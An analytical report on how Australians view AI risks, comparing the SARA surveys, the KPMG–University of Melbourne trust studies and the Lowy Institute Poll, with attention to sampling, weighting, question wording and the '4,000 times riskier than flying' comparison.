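# What Australians think about the risks of AI: the SARA surveys, the KPMG–University of Melbourne trust studies and the Lowy Institute Poll

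## Who surveys Australians about AI, and how are the surveys made?

Since 2020, universities, think tanks, polling firms and campaigners have asked Australians whether they trust artificial intelligence (AI), how dangerous they think it is and what the government should do about it. Three survey programmes matter most. The Survey Assessing Risks from AI (SARA) covers the dangers in the most detail, including human extinction. The trust studies, which the management scholar Nicole Gillespie leads with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, are the longest series. The Lowy Institute Poll has included only one question about AI, in 2024 and again in 2026, but it uses a better sample than the other two.

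### The three programmes

Researchers at the University of Queensland and Ready Research, an Australian research group, designed SARA to give governments and companies evidence for decisions about AI safety. They report that SARA 2024 ran online from 18 January to 5 February 2024 and surveyed 1,141 adults. The Online Research Unit, a commercial survey company, drew respondents from its panel to fill quotas for gender, age group and state or territory. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund paid for the survey. The fund supports projects of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider an AI catastrophe one of the world's most serious problems. The researchers also argued openly for government action, presenting the results in *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* (Noetel, Saeri and Graham, 2024) as a reason for the government to "step up". None of this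 makes the reported percentages false, and if the funding influenced the survey, it more likely affected the choice of questions, which covered 14 possible harms and raised extinction directly.

The public summaries of SARA 2025 give less detail. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026), which argues for AI-specific regulation, gives the number of respondents (933) and some results. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) adds the technical report's date, 26 November 2025. Neither gives the panel, the fieldwork dates or the funder. Readers can't tell from these summaries alone whether differences between the 2024 and 2025 figures reflect changes in opinion or in method.

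For the first trust study, *Trust In Artificial Intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and Curtis (2020) surveyed only Australians, more than 2,500 of them, in June and July 2020. The University of Queensland's *Australians lack trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes the next round, which surveyed more than 6,000 people in Australia, the United States, Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom. University of Queensland and KPMG's *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* covered 17 countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The latest round, from the University of Melbourne, is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). It surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, with 1,001 to 1,098 in each country. Dynata, an international panel company, supplied the respondents. The Australian respondents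 had a mean age of 50, and 44% had a university degree.

KPMG Australia, KPMG International and the University of Melbourne paid for that round. KPMG sells advice on AI. Three of its advisers on the 2020 report also sat on the advisory group for the 2025 report. The university researchers say they ran the study independently.

Gillespie and colleagues assigned each respondent at random to one of four subjects: generative AI (which produces text and images on request), AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. Questions about AI in society then referred to that subject. A single Australian figure for "trust in AI" is therefore an average across four different subjects, with about 250 Australians assigned to each. Comparisons with 2022 leave out generative AI because the earlier survey did not ask about it.

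The Lowy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank in Sydney, has run its poll since 2005. According to *Poll 2026* (Lyons-Jones, 2026), the Social Research Centre interviewed 2,013 adults between 2 and 15 March 2026. The report also gives the 2024 AI result, but not that round's sample size or dates. The institute finished moving from telephone interviews to a mainly online panel in 2019, according to the same report, so that switch cannot explain any difference between the 2024 and 2026 AI results.

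### Other surveys, and who stands behind them

Four more surveys help check these three. Roy Morgan, a polling company, collected answers by text message for *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025). Herrington, Biddle and colleagues (2026) used the Australian National University's regular poll for *AI Adoption in Australia*, in partnership with Google. Talbot Mills Research did the fieldwork for SafeAI's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026). SafeAI is a campaign of the Minderoo Foundation, a large Australian charity. *Australians back AI rules as trust gap remains wide* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a survey by the Tech Policy Design Institute, a Canberra think tank that started at the Australian National University.

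| Survey | Fieldwork | Australians | Source of respondents | Money or sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARA 2024 | 18 January–5 February 2024 | 1,141 | Quota panel (Online Research Unit), with MRP | Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund |
| SARA 2025 | No dates in summaries; report of 26 November 2025 | 933 | Not in summaries | Not in summaries |
| Trust study 2020 | June–July 2020 | Over 2,500 | Nationally representative sample | University of Queensland with KPMG |
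| Trust study 2024–25 | November 2024–mid-January 2025 | 1,001–1,098 | Quota panels (Dynata) | KPMG and University of Melbourne |
| Lowy Poll 2026 | 2–15 March 2026 | 2,013 | Probability panel (Life in Australia) | Lowy Institute |
| Roy Morgan | 2–4 October 2025 | 3,543 | Text-message survey | No outside client named |
| Australian National University | 8–19 October 2025 | 3,577 | Online Research Unit's consumer panel | Partnership with Google |
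| Minderoo/Talbot Mills | 20–28 January 2026 | 2,010 | Online, with quotas | Minderoo Foundation |
| Tech Policy Design Institute | Results published May 2026 | Over 2,300, plus focus groups | Not in press coverage | No funder in press coverage |

SafeAI openly campaigns for AI rules. The Tech Policy Design Institute describes itself as independent, but its executive director used the survey to argue that regulation is the foundation for trust and adoption, so it is also an advocate. SARA's authors and funder want stronger protection against catastrophe. KPMG and Google have a commercial interest in people using AI. The Lowy Poll contains no argument for any AI policy. Because the sponsors' interests differ, a result found in several of these surveys deserves more confidence than a result found in only one.

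### Quota panels and probability panels

A quota panel is a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys online, usually for small rewards. The survey company invites members until it has enough people in each group, such as women, people over 65 and Queenslanders. Talbot Mills used "interlocked" quotas, which set targets for combinations of traits (women under 30 in a given region, say) instead of for each trait separately. With either method, the sample matches the Australian population on the chosen traits but otherwise resembles the people who join survey panels. SARA 2024 and the Australian National University survey both used the Online Research Unit's panel, so their results might agree only because that company's members are unusual in some way.

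A probability panel selects its members at random, and nobody can volunteer. According to the Social Research Centre's *Life in Australia™ methods* (2024), the centre has recruited its panel of around 10,000 adults through random telephone numbers, residential addresses and text messages. It interviews members without internet access by phone. The centre says this panel gives more accurate estimates than opt-in panels. It is describing its own product, but the reasoning is sound, because a company that knows each person's chance of selection can correct for differences in those chances.

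Random selection is less of an advantage than it sounds. For the 2026 Lowy Poll, 82.1% of the panel members whom the centre invited completed the survey. But only 6.5% of the people it had originally approached joined the panel, and some of those later dropped out, so the overall response rate was 2.6%. The centre relies on weighting to make up for the missing people, about 97 in every 100 of those randomly selected. It also interviews only in English.

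The people missing from online surveys may matter more than usual when the topic is AI. People who fill in online questionnaires for gift cards are probably more comfortable with technology than people who don't, and SafeAI found that people who use AI are less likely than others to think its risks outweigh its benefits. That would make online panels understate worry about AI, though this is a guess about the direction of the bias, with no estimate of its size.

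### The margin of error

If pollsters drew many random samples from the same population, 95 in 100 of their results would fall within the margin of error of the true figure. For a share *p* among *n* people, the margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). When opinion splits evenly, *p* is 0.5 and the margin is 0.98/√*n*, or roughly 1/√*n*. This gives a margin of about 3 percentage points for SARA 2024, which had 1,141 respondents, 3.3 points for SARA 2025 and 2.2 points for the Lowy Poll of 2026. The margin is more than 6 points for the 250 or so Australians who answered about a single use of AI in the latest trust study.

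The margin of error shrinks as a result approaches 0% or 100%. In Roy Morgan's table, a sample of 1,000 has a margin of 3 points either way for a result of 50%, but 1.9 points for a result of 90%. The margin for a change between two polls of equal size is √2 times the margin for either poll, so two polls of 2,000 people need to differ by about 3 points before the change means much. Weighting also reduces precision. The Lowy Poll has a "design effect" of 1.13, which means that its 2,013 respondents give as much information as a simple random sample of about 1,780, and the margin rises from 2.2 to 2.3 points.

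The formula for sampling error assumes random selection. SafeAI reports a sampling error of 2.2 points for a quota sample, as many pollsters do, but the formula doesn't account for who joins survey panels. For quota surveys, the margin is best read as a minimum.

### How MRP corrects a lopsided sample

SARA 2024 adjusted its figures by multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP). The second half of the name is the easier part. Suppose that 30% of adults have a degree and 70% do not, but that a sample of 1,000 contains 500 graduates and 500 others. Suppose also that 60% of the graduates and 80% of the others favour some policy. The raw result is 70%. Poststratification takes the opinion of each group and weights it by the group's true share of the population:

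0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 80% = 18% + 56% = 74%.

The surplus of graduates had pulled the raw figure down by 4 points.

Simple arithmetic is enough when there are only two groups, but SARA 2024 used the 2021 Census to adjust for sex, age, state or territory and education all at once. Two sexes, eight states and territories and, for example, six age bands and five levels of education make 480 groups. With 1,141 respondents, that is an average of fewer than three people per group. If the only two elderly male graduates from Tasmania in the sample both oppose a policy, that is weak evidence that all such men do. The multilevel regression therefore also uses the answers of similar people. It estimates how opinion varies with each trait across the whole sample, then moves the estimate for a small group towards what those patterns predict. The fewer people the group contains, the further its estimate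 moves. The 480 estimates are then averaged, with each group weighted by its population in the census.

Herrington and colleagues used a simpler method called raking, which adjusts how much each respondent's answers count until the sample matches the population on age, sex, education and employment.

Neither method can correct for differences between panel members and other people in the same group. In the example above, if 80% of non-graduates on the panel favour the policy but only 70% of non-graduates in the country do, the true figure is 67%. MRP still estimates 74%, and its confidence interval does not account for this error.

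### How wording moves the answers

A forced choice offers two opposed answers and no middle option. Removing the middle option can change the result a lot, as Talbot Mills showed in January 2026. When offered three approaches to AI rules, 36% of respondents chose strict rules, while most preferred "a balanced approach". Talbot Mills then asked the balanced group which way they leaned, "even if only slightly", and the total for strict rules rose to 69%. Both figures come from the same people in the same sitting, but the higher one includes many mild leanings. The lower one also has a problem, because few people would object to the middle option. It was offered to Minderoo Foundation (2025) focus groups and later to survey respondents, and it promised "clear rules to protect people" that would "still allow innovation".

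Noetel reports several SARA 2025 results from forced-choice questions, including whether people worry more that the government will regulate AI too little or too much. The two shares add up to exactly 100%, so the results don't show anyone who worries about neither. Uncertainty can also go unrecorded in less obvious ways. When Talbot Mills asked whether the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, 21% said they were unsure. On a very similar question in the Lowy Poll two months later, about 2% gave no view either way.

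Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they hear, which survey researchers call acquiescence. To guard against it, Roy Morgan asked half its sample whether AI "creates more problems than it solves" and the other half whether it solves more than it creates. If 10 people in 100 agreed with anything and the other 90 split 54 to 36 in favour of "more problems", the first wording would yield 64% for "more problems" and the reversed wording 54%. The average would be 59%, close to the 60% among the people who gave a real answer. Roy Morgan published only the combined figure, so the size of the effect in its survey is unknown. Its question on human extinction had no reversed version. The trust studies report the share of people who agree that AI regulation is necessary, which may be a few points too high for the same reason.

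Finally, people will answer questions about things they have never considered. In the latest trust study, 90% of Australians were unaware of any law or policy on AI in their country, yet Gillespie and colleagues still reported how many thought the current laws were adequate. Only 9% of Talbot Mills's respondents had heard of the government's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan, but after a short description, most thought these could be effective. SARA 2025 asked whether people would accept a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Hardly anyone can have had a view on that trade-off before reading the question. The answers are first reactions to the question as worded, and they might well have been different if it had spelled out what people would give up during the delay, such as medical treatments.

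## How seriously do Australians take the risk of an AI catastrophe?

Most Australians agree that the world should try to prevent an AI catastrophe, but far fewer expect one. In SARA 2024, 80% agreed that preventing human extinction from AI should be a global priority. About a third thought it at least "moderately likely" that AI would cause extinction within 50 years. When Roy Morgan asked a blunter question about a shorter period, a quarter of respondents said AI presents a risk of extinction.

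### The harms people worry about

In 2024, Noetel and colleagues asked SARA respondents about 14 possible harms from AI. Respondents were most concerned about AI systems acting in ways that are unsafe, untrustworthy and out of line with human values. Their other top worries were cyber attacks, autonomous weapons, unemployment and AI failures that damage critical infrastructure. They worried least about AI-assisted surveillance and bias in automated decisions.

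The top concern on the list, untrustworthy AI, is very broad. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing facts and someone who fears a machine takeover could both say they are very concerned about it, so its first place is weaker evidence of a fear of catastrophe than it looks. The worries about weapons and infrastructure are more specific and suggest that many people have large physical harms in mind.

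People rarely bring up catastrophe themselves, though. Roy Morgan asked respondents who thought AI creates more problems than it solves to explain why in their own words. The most common reasons were the loss of critical thinking and creativity (20%), inaccurate answers (19%), environmental damage (18%), misinformation and deepfakes (17%) and job losses (14%). None of the top five involved mass death. SafeAI's February 2026 report listed jobs, privacy and criminal misuse as the leading concerns. These answers don't contradict SARA, because a person can believe that extinction is possible and still name a more everyday reason for disliking AI. But they suggest that Australians take catastrophe seriously when a researcher raises it and otherwise don't think about it much.

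### A third or a quarter?

SARA 2024 respondents judged AI the third most likely cause of human extinction, behind nuclear war and climate change and ahead of pandemics and asteroids. One in three of the respondents thought extinction by AI was at least moderately likely.

Roy Morgan asked Australians a yes-or-no question about whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction" within 20 years. The share who said yes rose from 20% in 2023 to 25% in October 2025. Chance would not usually produce a rise that large unless the 2023 sample had fewer than about 300 people.

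The two surveys ask about different periods, which explains part of the gap between them. A 0.4% annual chance of extinction by AI comes to 7.7% over Roy Morgan's 20 years and 18% over SARA's 50. Someone who believed in that annual chance might well answer no to Roy Morgan and "moderately likely" to SARA. Anyone who expects really dangerous systems only after 2045 would have even more reason to answer the two questions differently.

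The wording is harder to interpret. Taken literally, Roy Morgan's question should have drawn more agreement than SARA's, since even a 1% chance of extinction is a risk, and hardly anyone would call 1% "moderately likely". It drew less, probably because many people heard the question as "Will AI wipe us out by 2045?" and answered no if they thought the chance was small. SARA offered grades of likelihood, and people without a firm view can choose a moderate answer more easily than they can say yes to human extinction. "Moderately likely" also has no agreed numerical meaning, so one respondent may mean 10% and another 50%.

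Roy Morgan's results by age suggest that its question about extinction measured more than a general dislike of AI. People over 65 were the most likely to say that AI creates more problems than it solves, but the least likely to see a risk of extinction (21%). People aged 25 to 34 were the most likely to see that risk (32%). Men (26%) and women (24%) barely differed.

The 80% who want preventing extinction from AI to be a global priority needn't think extinction is likely, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. Respondents also gave up nothing by agreeing with the statement, and it placed AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, which many people already regard as serious. Noetel and colleagues described the result as support for making AI risk a priority "on par with" those two dangers. That is a stronger claim than the one respondents agreed with, because a government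 can prioritise three problems and still spend most of its effort on one.

A third survey, by the Australian National University's National Security College, asked about 6,000 people in July 2025 to rate 15 possible threats to the country over the next decade. Startup Daily's *Around 3 in every four Australians see AI has a threat* (2025) reports that "the use of artificial intelligence to attack Australian people and businesses" came first, with 77% calling it a major or moderate threat and 40% calling it major. A severe economic crisis followed at 75%. Climate change reached 67% and military conflict 64%.

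AI ranked above climate change in this survey and below it in SARA's list of causes of extinction. The two results are compatible because the college's item involves a human attacker, and even a wave of AI-written scams would count. The item supports SARA's finding that Australians worry about cyber attacks and other misuse, but it is almost no evidence of whether they expect AI to end civilisation. Respondents also rated all 15 threats as more serious in July 2025 than different respondents had in November 2024, so some of the worry about AI may reflect a general rise in anxiety.

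### Did the survey draw out more concern than people feel?

When SARA 2024 came out, a reader commented online that the answers looked surprisingly close to the views of specialists in existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), and that the survey might therefore have led people to express more concern than they feel. The reader was also puzzled that respondents leaned towards supporting AI development yet wanted to halt it. Two-thirds had backed a six-month pause to let regulators catch up.

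One of the SARA authors replied that the figures were not so surprising, because a public survey linked to an earlier forecasting tournament had also produced a high estimate for AI, about 5%. The author added that most people are bad at judging probabilities between 0.001% and 10%. On the apparent contradiction, the author said people may like a technology and still want the government to protect them from its worst effects, much as Australians support both buying nuclear-powered submarines and banning nuclear weapons. But the author conceded that the team did not know whether people would have answered differently if the questions had made the trade-offs clearer.

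That concession matters most for the six-month pause. The question mentioned a benefit, that regulators could catch up, but no drawbacks, and most people would expect to lose very little in six months. The two-thirds support is therefore evidence that people are well disposed towards caution, but poor evidence of what they would give up for it.

SARA 2025 asked Australians directly about the sacrifices they would make to reduce the risk. Noetel reports that 80% would support a 10-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and that a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and adding 20 years to human lifespans.

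These questions are better than the one about the pause, and the answers still favour caution. A 50-year delay would mean that most of today's adults never saw much benefit from advanced AI. But respondents to the delay question had to assume a 5% risk, even if they thought the true risk was close to zero. The 80% figure therefore measures what Australians would want if the risk were that high, not how many believe it is.

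The answers were much less one-sided when the researchers named large benefits. Only half refused the gamble on climate change and longer lives, which carried a 1% risk, while 80% supported the 10-year delay when the risk was 5%. The lower risk could account for some of that difference, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of naming the benefits, but it fits the author's earlier suspicion that trade-offs would change the answers.

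The half who refused were not maximising their own life expectancy. If a catastrophe would kill someone with 40 years left to live, accepting the gamble loses them an expected 0.4 years (1% of 40) and gains them 19.8 (99% of 20). There are decent reasons to refuse anyway. Some people think nobody may gamble with everyone's life, some count the loss of all future generations, and some don't believe the promised benefits. But others may have reacted to the word "catastrophe" and ignored the number. All the probabilities in these questions (5%, 0.5% and 1%) fall in the range where, according to SARA, most people judge badly. A simple test would be to offer half the sample a cut from 5% to 0.5% and the other half a cut from 5% to 4%. If both halves gave the same answers, it would show that people were ignoring the numbers.

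### Is AI "4,000 times" riskier than flying?

In SARA 2025, 94% of Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel compares this with aviation's risk of death, which is 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year. He writes that expert forecasters put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher, and that AI experts put it 30,000 times higher. Neither Noetel's article nor the University of Queensland's summary shows the calculation. The one below is a reconstruction, and the team may have done it differently.

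Noetel's range for catastrophic risk by 2100, from 2% to 12%, probably comes from the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, since it matches the tournament's results. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate short-term predictions, and experts on subjects such as AI, biological risks and nuclear weapons. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, within a five-year period, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving.

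Let *C* be the chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2100, and *E* the chance of extinction. Every extinction is also a catastrophe, so the chance of a catastrophe that stops short of extinction is *C* − *E*. With 8 billion people alive and 75 years to go, the expected deaths a year are:

[(*C* − *E*) × 800 million + *E* × 8 billion] / 75

| Reconstruction | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
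| Chance of catastrophe from AI by 2100 (*C*) | 2.13% | 12% |
| Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 (*E*) | 0.38% | 3% |
| Expected deaths, catastrophe short of extinction | 14 million | 72 million |
| Expected deaths, extinction | 30 million | 240 million |
| Expected deaths a year | 592,000 | 4.2 million |
| Multiple of 150 aviation deaths | about 3,900 | about 27,700 |

Both results are close to the published ones. If the team added the two kinds of death without removing the overlap, the multiples would be about 4,200 and 29,900, and the experts' multiple would be even closer to the published one. Noetel's comparison with five Dreamliners crashing every day also fits, because 592,000 deaths a year is about 1,620 a day, or 324 per aircraft.

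The aviation figure is on the low side, but this matters little because higher estimates still leave the superforecasters' multiple above 1,000. International Air Transport Association figures published by Avionews show 244 deaths on board in 2024, 394 in 2025 and an average of 198 a year over five years. Using that average lowers the multiple from 3,900 to about 3,000. Euronews (2025) cites Massachusetts Institute of Technology research that puts the risk at one death per 13.7 million boardings in 2018–2022, a little over twice Noetel's rate. That would lower the multiple to about 1,800.

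A more serious problem is that Noetel describes this as the risk that Australians "currently" face, but the calculation spreads a century's risk evenly over 75 years. The forecasters didn't expect an even spread. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% by 2030, 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100. A 0.01% chance of 800 million deaths is 80,000 expected deaths over the eight years to 2030, or 10,000 a year. That is roughly 70 times the aviation figure, rather than 4,000 times. The experts' estimate for 2030 was 35 times higher, at 0.35%, so their multiple is still in the thousands.

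However, the tournament ended just before ChatGPT was released, and AI has advanced a lot since then. A superforecaster who gave 0.01% in 2022 might well give a higher figure today.

The comparison also sets expected deaths against observed ones. Investigators count the people who die in air crashes, whereas the figure of 592,000 AI deaths a year is a small, guessed probability multiplied by a huge toll. About two-thirds of it comes from the 0.38% chance of extinction. The superforecasters' estimate implies a chance of nearly 98% that no such catastrophe happens this century. Noetel credits the whole range of 2% to 12% to people with "proven track records" in prediction tournaments, but that describes only the superforecasters, at the bottom of the range, and their record is on short-term questions.

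Expected deaths can be a useful measure. Governments use it to decide how much to spend on preventing rare disasters, and even a small chance of killing everyone is a grave matter. But it gives odd results as a safety standard. The superforecasters put the chance of a natural catastrophe by 2100 at 0.05%, which by the same method makes nature about 35 times riskier than flying. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year, over 6,000 times Noetel's figure for aviation, and most people still drive. For expected deaths from AI extinction alone to fall to 150 a year, the annual chance of extinction would have to be about 1 in 53 million, and no one knows how to measure a probability that small.

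Respondents very probably didn't have any of this in mind. "As safe as flying" is a familiar way of saying "very safe", and few people would tell a researcher that they want AI to be more dangerous than a plane. Some were probably thinking of self-driving cars or medical software, where counting deaths makes sense. Others may have meant that AI should go through the kind of testing, licensing and accident investigation that aircraft do. The 94% is good evidence that Australians want high safety standards, but it doesn't show that they considered and rejected the level of catastrophic risk that experts estimate. The question about a 1% risk comes closer to testing that, and the public split in half on it.

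### Newer estimates from experts

Three of the SARA researchers have since helped to gather expert opinion for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The 272 experts went through three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies took no further measures. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for cyberattacks and weapons. With "pragmatic" safety measures, they still gave all 24 at least a 5% chance.

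The Delphi figures are far higher than the superforecasters' 0.01% by 2030, but most of the difference probably comes from the definition of catastrophe. The superforecasters' tournament required about 800 million deaths. In the Delphi study, catastrophic harm could mean more than 1 million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy, even if nobody died. The experts gave false or misleading information a 12.8% chance of catastrophic harm, which is probably not a forecast of a million deaths. Because the definitions differ, the Delphi figures can't be used in the aviation formula to update the multiple.

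Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as a summary of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies, and they acknowledge that some biases may have inflated them. The experts rated only the risks in their own fields, and people who choose to study a danger may think it larger than others do. In UQ News' *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), co-author Neil Thompson returned to the comparison with aviation, saying the industry would treat risks at this level as "intolerable". This version of the argument doesn't require converting everything into deaths a year, but it still depends on the experts' guesses.

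When the experts were asked to choose their top three concerns from all 24 risks, 26.8% picked cyberattacks and weapons, more than picked any other risk. Both were also among the Australian public's leading worries in SARA 2024. Surveillance was near the bottom for the public, but it was part of the experts' third most common choice, picked by 22.1%. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines that category as large-scale disinformation, malicious surveillance, and automated censorship and propaganda.

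## Do Australians trust AI, and do they think it is worth the risk?

About a third of Australians are willing to trust AI, and about a third think its benefits outweigh its risks. Opinion has become more negative since 2022, although far more people now use AI at work. In surveys since late 2024, the share who think the risks outweigh the benefits ranges from 46% to 65%, partly because the surveys treat undecided people differently.

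### What the trust studies mean by trust

Gillespie and colleagues define trust as a willingness to make yourself vulnerable to an AI system because you expect it to work well. You might do this by relying on its output or giving it personal information. They measure trust with seven questions about how willing people are to do such things, on a scale from 1 (completely unwilling) to 7 (completely willing), where 4 means neither willing nor unwilling.

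In the late 2024 round of the KPMG–University of Melbourne study, published in 2025, 36% of Australians were at least "somewhat" willing to trust AI, compared with 46% of people across all 47 countries. The other 64% of Australians included people who were neither willing nor unwilling, as well as those who were unwilling. Across the 47 countries, those groups made up 19% and 35% of people. Australia's average score was 3.6, just below the midpoint, which suggests mild reluctance more than hostility.

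Headlines about distrust of AI can obscure how many people are neutral. The University of Queensland (2021) announced that 72% of people in five countries "don't trust" AI, but that figure almost certainly includes neutral answers. In the 2020 study, Gillespie and colleagues found that 31% of Australians were willing to trust AI in general, 39% were unwilling and 30% were neither.

The 36% is also an average over four uses of AI, since each respondent answered about only one. Internationally, 52% of people would trust AI in healthcare, 45% AI in general, 44% generative AI and 42% AI in hiring and promotion. The average of those four figures is the published 46%. The healthcare system in the question advises a doctor, so some of the extra trust is probably trust in the doctor. Australians made a similar distinction in 2020, when 49% supported AI for diagnosis and treatment but only 34% for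 managing staff. Questions about four other uses could easily have produced a different headline figure from the same people.

### Useful, but not safe

Gillespie and colleagues asked separately whether AI systems deserve trust, and found that 54% of Australians think they are competent and helpful but only 41% think they are safe and secure to use. The international figures are 65% and 52%, so Australians are more doubtful on both counts, but the gap between usefulness and safety is 13 points in both cases. A later SafeAI survey supports the 54% figure, with 60% of respondents in January 2026 saying they thought AI's answers were mostly or highly reliable.

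This helps to explain why half of Australians use AI regularly although only 36% are willing to trust it. A person can ask a chatbot for a recipe but refuse to share their medical records with it. "Regularly" also includes people who use AI only once every few months.

The acceptance and emotion figures also need care because they include everyone who answered "moderately" or higher on a five-point scale. By that count, 49% of Australians accept the use of AI, 62% are worried about it, 45% are optimistic and 36% are excited. Respondents rated each emotion separately, so a person can be both worried and optimistic. Only 15% to 17% of people in Australia and New Zealand accept AI "highly" or "completely", the lowest shares of any countries in the study.

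### How unusual are Australians?

Ten of the 47 countries ranked below Australia on trust in AI, including Canada, Germany and Japan, and Finland came last at 25%. Much of the gap between Australia's 36% and the international figure of 46% comes from emerging economies such as Nigeria and India, where trust is much higher, and the average for advanced economies was 39%. In the five-country study of 2021, Australians were "leading the pack" in distrust, according to the University of Queensland, but trust in Canada and Germany has since fallen slightly below Australia's.

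Australia's acceptance of AI, at 49%, is 16 points below the average for advanced economies (65%), whereas its trust figure is only 3 points below. Australia also had the lowest share of people in all 47 countries who said that the benefits of AI outweigh the risks (30%).

Australia's last place is uncertain. New Zealand and the Netherlands were at 31%, and Canada, Sweden and Finland were at 32%. With about 1,000 respondents in each country, differences of less than about 4 points don't mean much. Ranking countries by average score would also put the Netherlands (3.5 out of 7) below Australia (3.6). It is safer to say that Australia is one of several sceptical rich countries at the bottom of the list.

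Australians' views seem to differ from those in other advanced economies because fewer Australians expect benefits from AI, not because more of them fear it. In Australia, 78% are concerned about harms from AI, almost the same as the average for advanced economies (79%), but 65% expect benefits, against 79% in advanced economies. The pattern is similar among people who have some experience of the kind of AI they were asked about. Of these, 55% in Australia have experienced or seen benefits, against 65% in advanced economies, while 37% have experienced or seen harms, against 40%.

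It is unclear why Australians expect so little from AI. Only 24% of Australians have had any training in AI, and Australians are less interested in learning about it than people in any other country in the study. Internationally, people with training are somewhat more likely to expect benefits, but the correlation is weak (0.25). Training could raise people's expectations, or people who expect little from AI could be less likely to seek training.

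### Which harms did the studies ask about?

The 2024–25 study listed 13 harms: cyber attacks, loss of human contact, misinformation, loss of skills, loss of privacy or intellectual property, manipulation, job losses, system failure, damage to human rights, inaccurate results, unequal access, environmental damage and bias. Gillespie and colleagues drew up the list after pilot surveys in which people described the risks in their own words. In Australia, the most common harm was loss of human contact, which 58% of respondents said they had encountered.

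The list does not include catastrophe. "System failure" and "manipulation or harmful use" could cover a disaster, but they could equally cover a crashed booking system or a scam. The 2020 study came closer, with a list of 12 challenges that included autonomous weapons, "critical AI failures" and AI that is "misaligned with human values". In that study, 49% of Australians thought misaligned AI was likely to affect large numbers of people in the country within ten years, compared with 45% for critical failures and 35% for autonomous weapons. All three were gone from the list by 2024.

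So the trust studies can't show how much fear of catastrophe contributes to low trust. In SafeAI's survey, when people were asked to name the biggest risk of AI in their own words, 10% described a loss of control or AI with the wrong goals, while 22% named job losses. This suggests that a minority may well judge AI mainly by the worst that could happen.

### Has trust fallen?

Gillespie and colleagues asked some questions in the same way in late 2022 and late 2024. Australian opinion became less favourable on every measure in the table.

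| Average answer | Scale | Australia, 2022 | Australia, 2024 | 17 countries, 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to rely on AI | 1–7 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 4.3 to 4.0 |
| AI systems are trustworthy | 1–7 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.8 to 4.6 |
| Benefits outweigh risks | 1–7 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.4 to 4.1 |
| Concern about harms | 1–5 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.3 to 3.4 |
| Worry | 1–5 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.6 to 3.0 |

A fall of 0.4 points on a seven-point scale is too large to be due to chance. If about 750 Australians answered each question in each round, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points (which would be typical for such a scale), the margin of error for the change would be about 0.15 points. The average Australian went from exactly neutral to slightly negative on benefits and risks, but is still slightly positive on trustworthiness.

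Over the same two years, the share of Australian employees using AI at work rose from 36% to 59%. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people lost some trust because they saw AI's mistakes for themselves. That is plausible, but the comparison with 2022 excludes generative AI, the kind most people had begun to use, so disappointment with chatbots would have had to spread to other kinds of AI. News coverage could also have lowered trust among people who had never used a chatbot.

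People who use AI trust it more than people who don't, but this is only weak evidence against the researchers' explanation. People who already like a technology tend to take it up first, so we can't learn much about how using AI affects trust by comparing users with non-users.

The fall looks less dramatic when the 2020 study is included. Trust in AI was already low that year, before most people had used a chatbot, and Australians' willingness to rely on AI was 3.7. It rose slightly by 2022 and then dropped below its 2020 level. However, the 2020 questions covered a different set of uses, including policing and investment, and that alone could account for a difference of 0.2.

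Other results from 2020 are harder to compare. In 2020, 43% of Australians thought the benefits of AI in general outweighed the risks, and 26% thought the opposite. In 2024, the figures were 30% and 46%, but three-quarters of respondents were asked about a specific use of AI. When the 2020 survey asked about specific uses, 32% thought the benefits outweighed the risks and 36% thought the opposite. Weighting the 2020 answers in the same proportions as in 2024 gives about 35% for benefits and 34% for risks. Opinion still seems to have worsened, but by much less than in the raw figures. The acceptance question changed completely between the two studies, so its results can't be compared.

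### The Lowy Poll: from 52% to 64%

The clearest evidence of a recent change comes from the Lowy Poll. The Lowy Institute asked people whether AI's "potential benefits" or its "potential risks to society" were greater. In 2024, 52% chose the risks and 45% the benefits. By March 2026, 64% chose the risks and 34% the benefits (Lowy Institute, *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

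Chance can't explain a rise of 12 points. Assume that the 2024 poll had about 2,000 respondents and the same design effect as the 2026 poll, 1.13. The margin of error for the change is then:

1.96 × √(1.13 × (0.52 × 0.48/2,000 + 0.64 × 0.36/2,013)) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points.

The rise is nearly four times as large. Even if the 2024 poll had reached only 500 people, the margin would be about 5 points.

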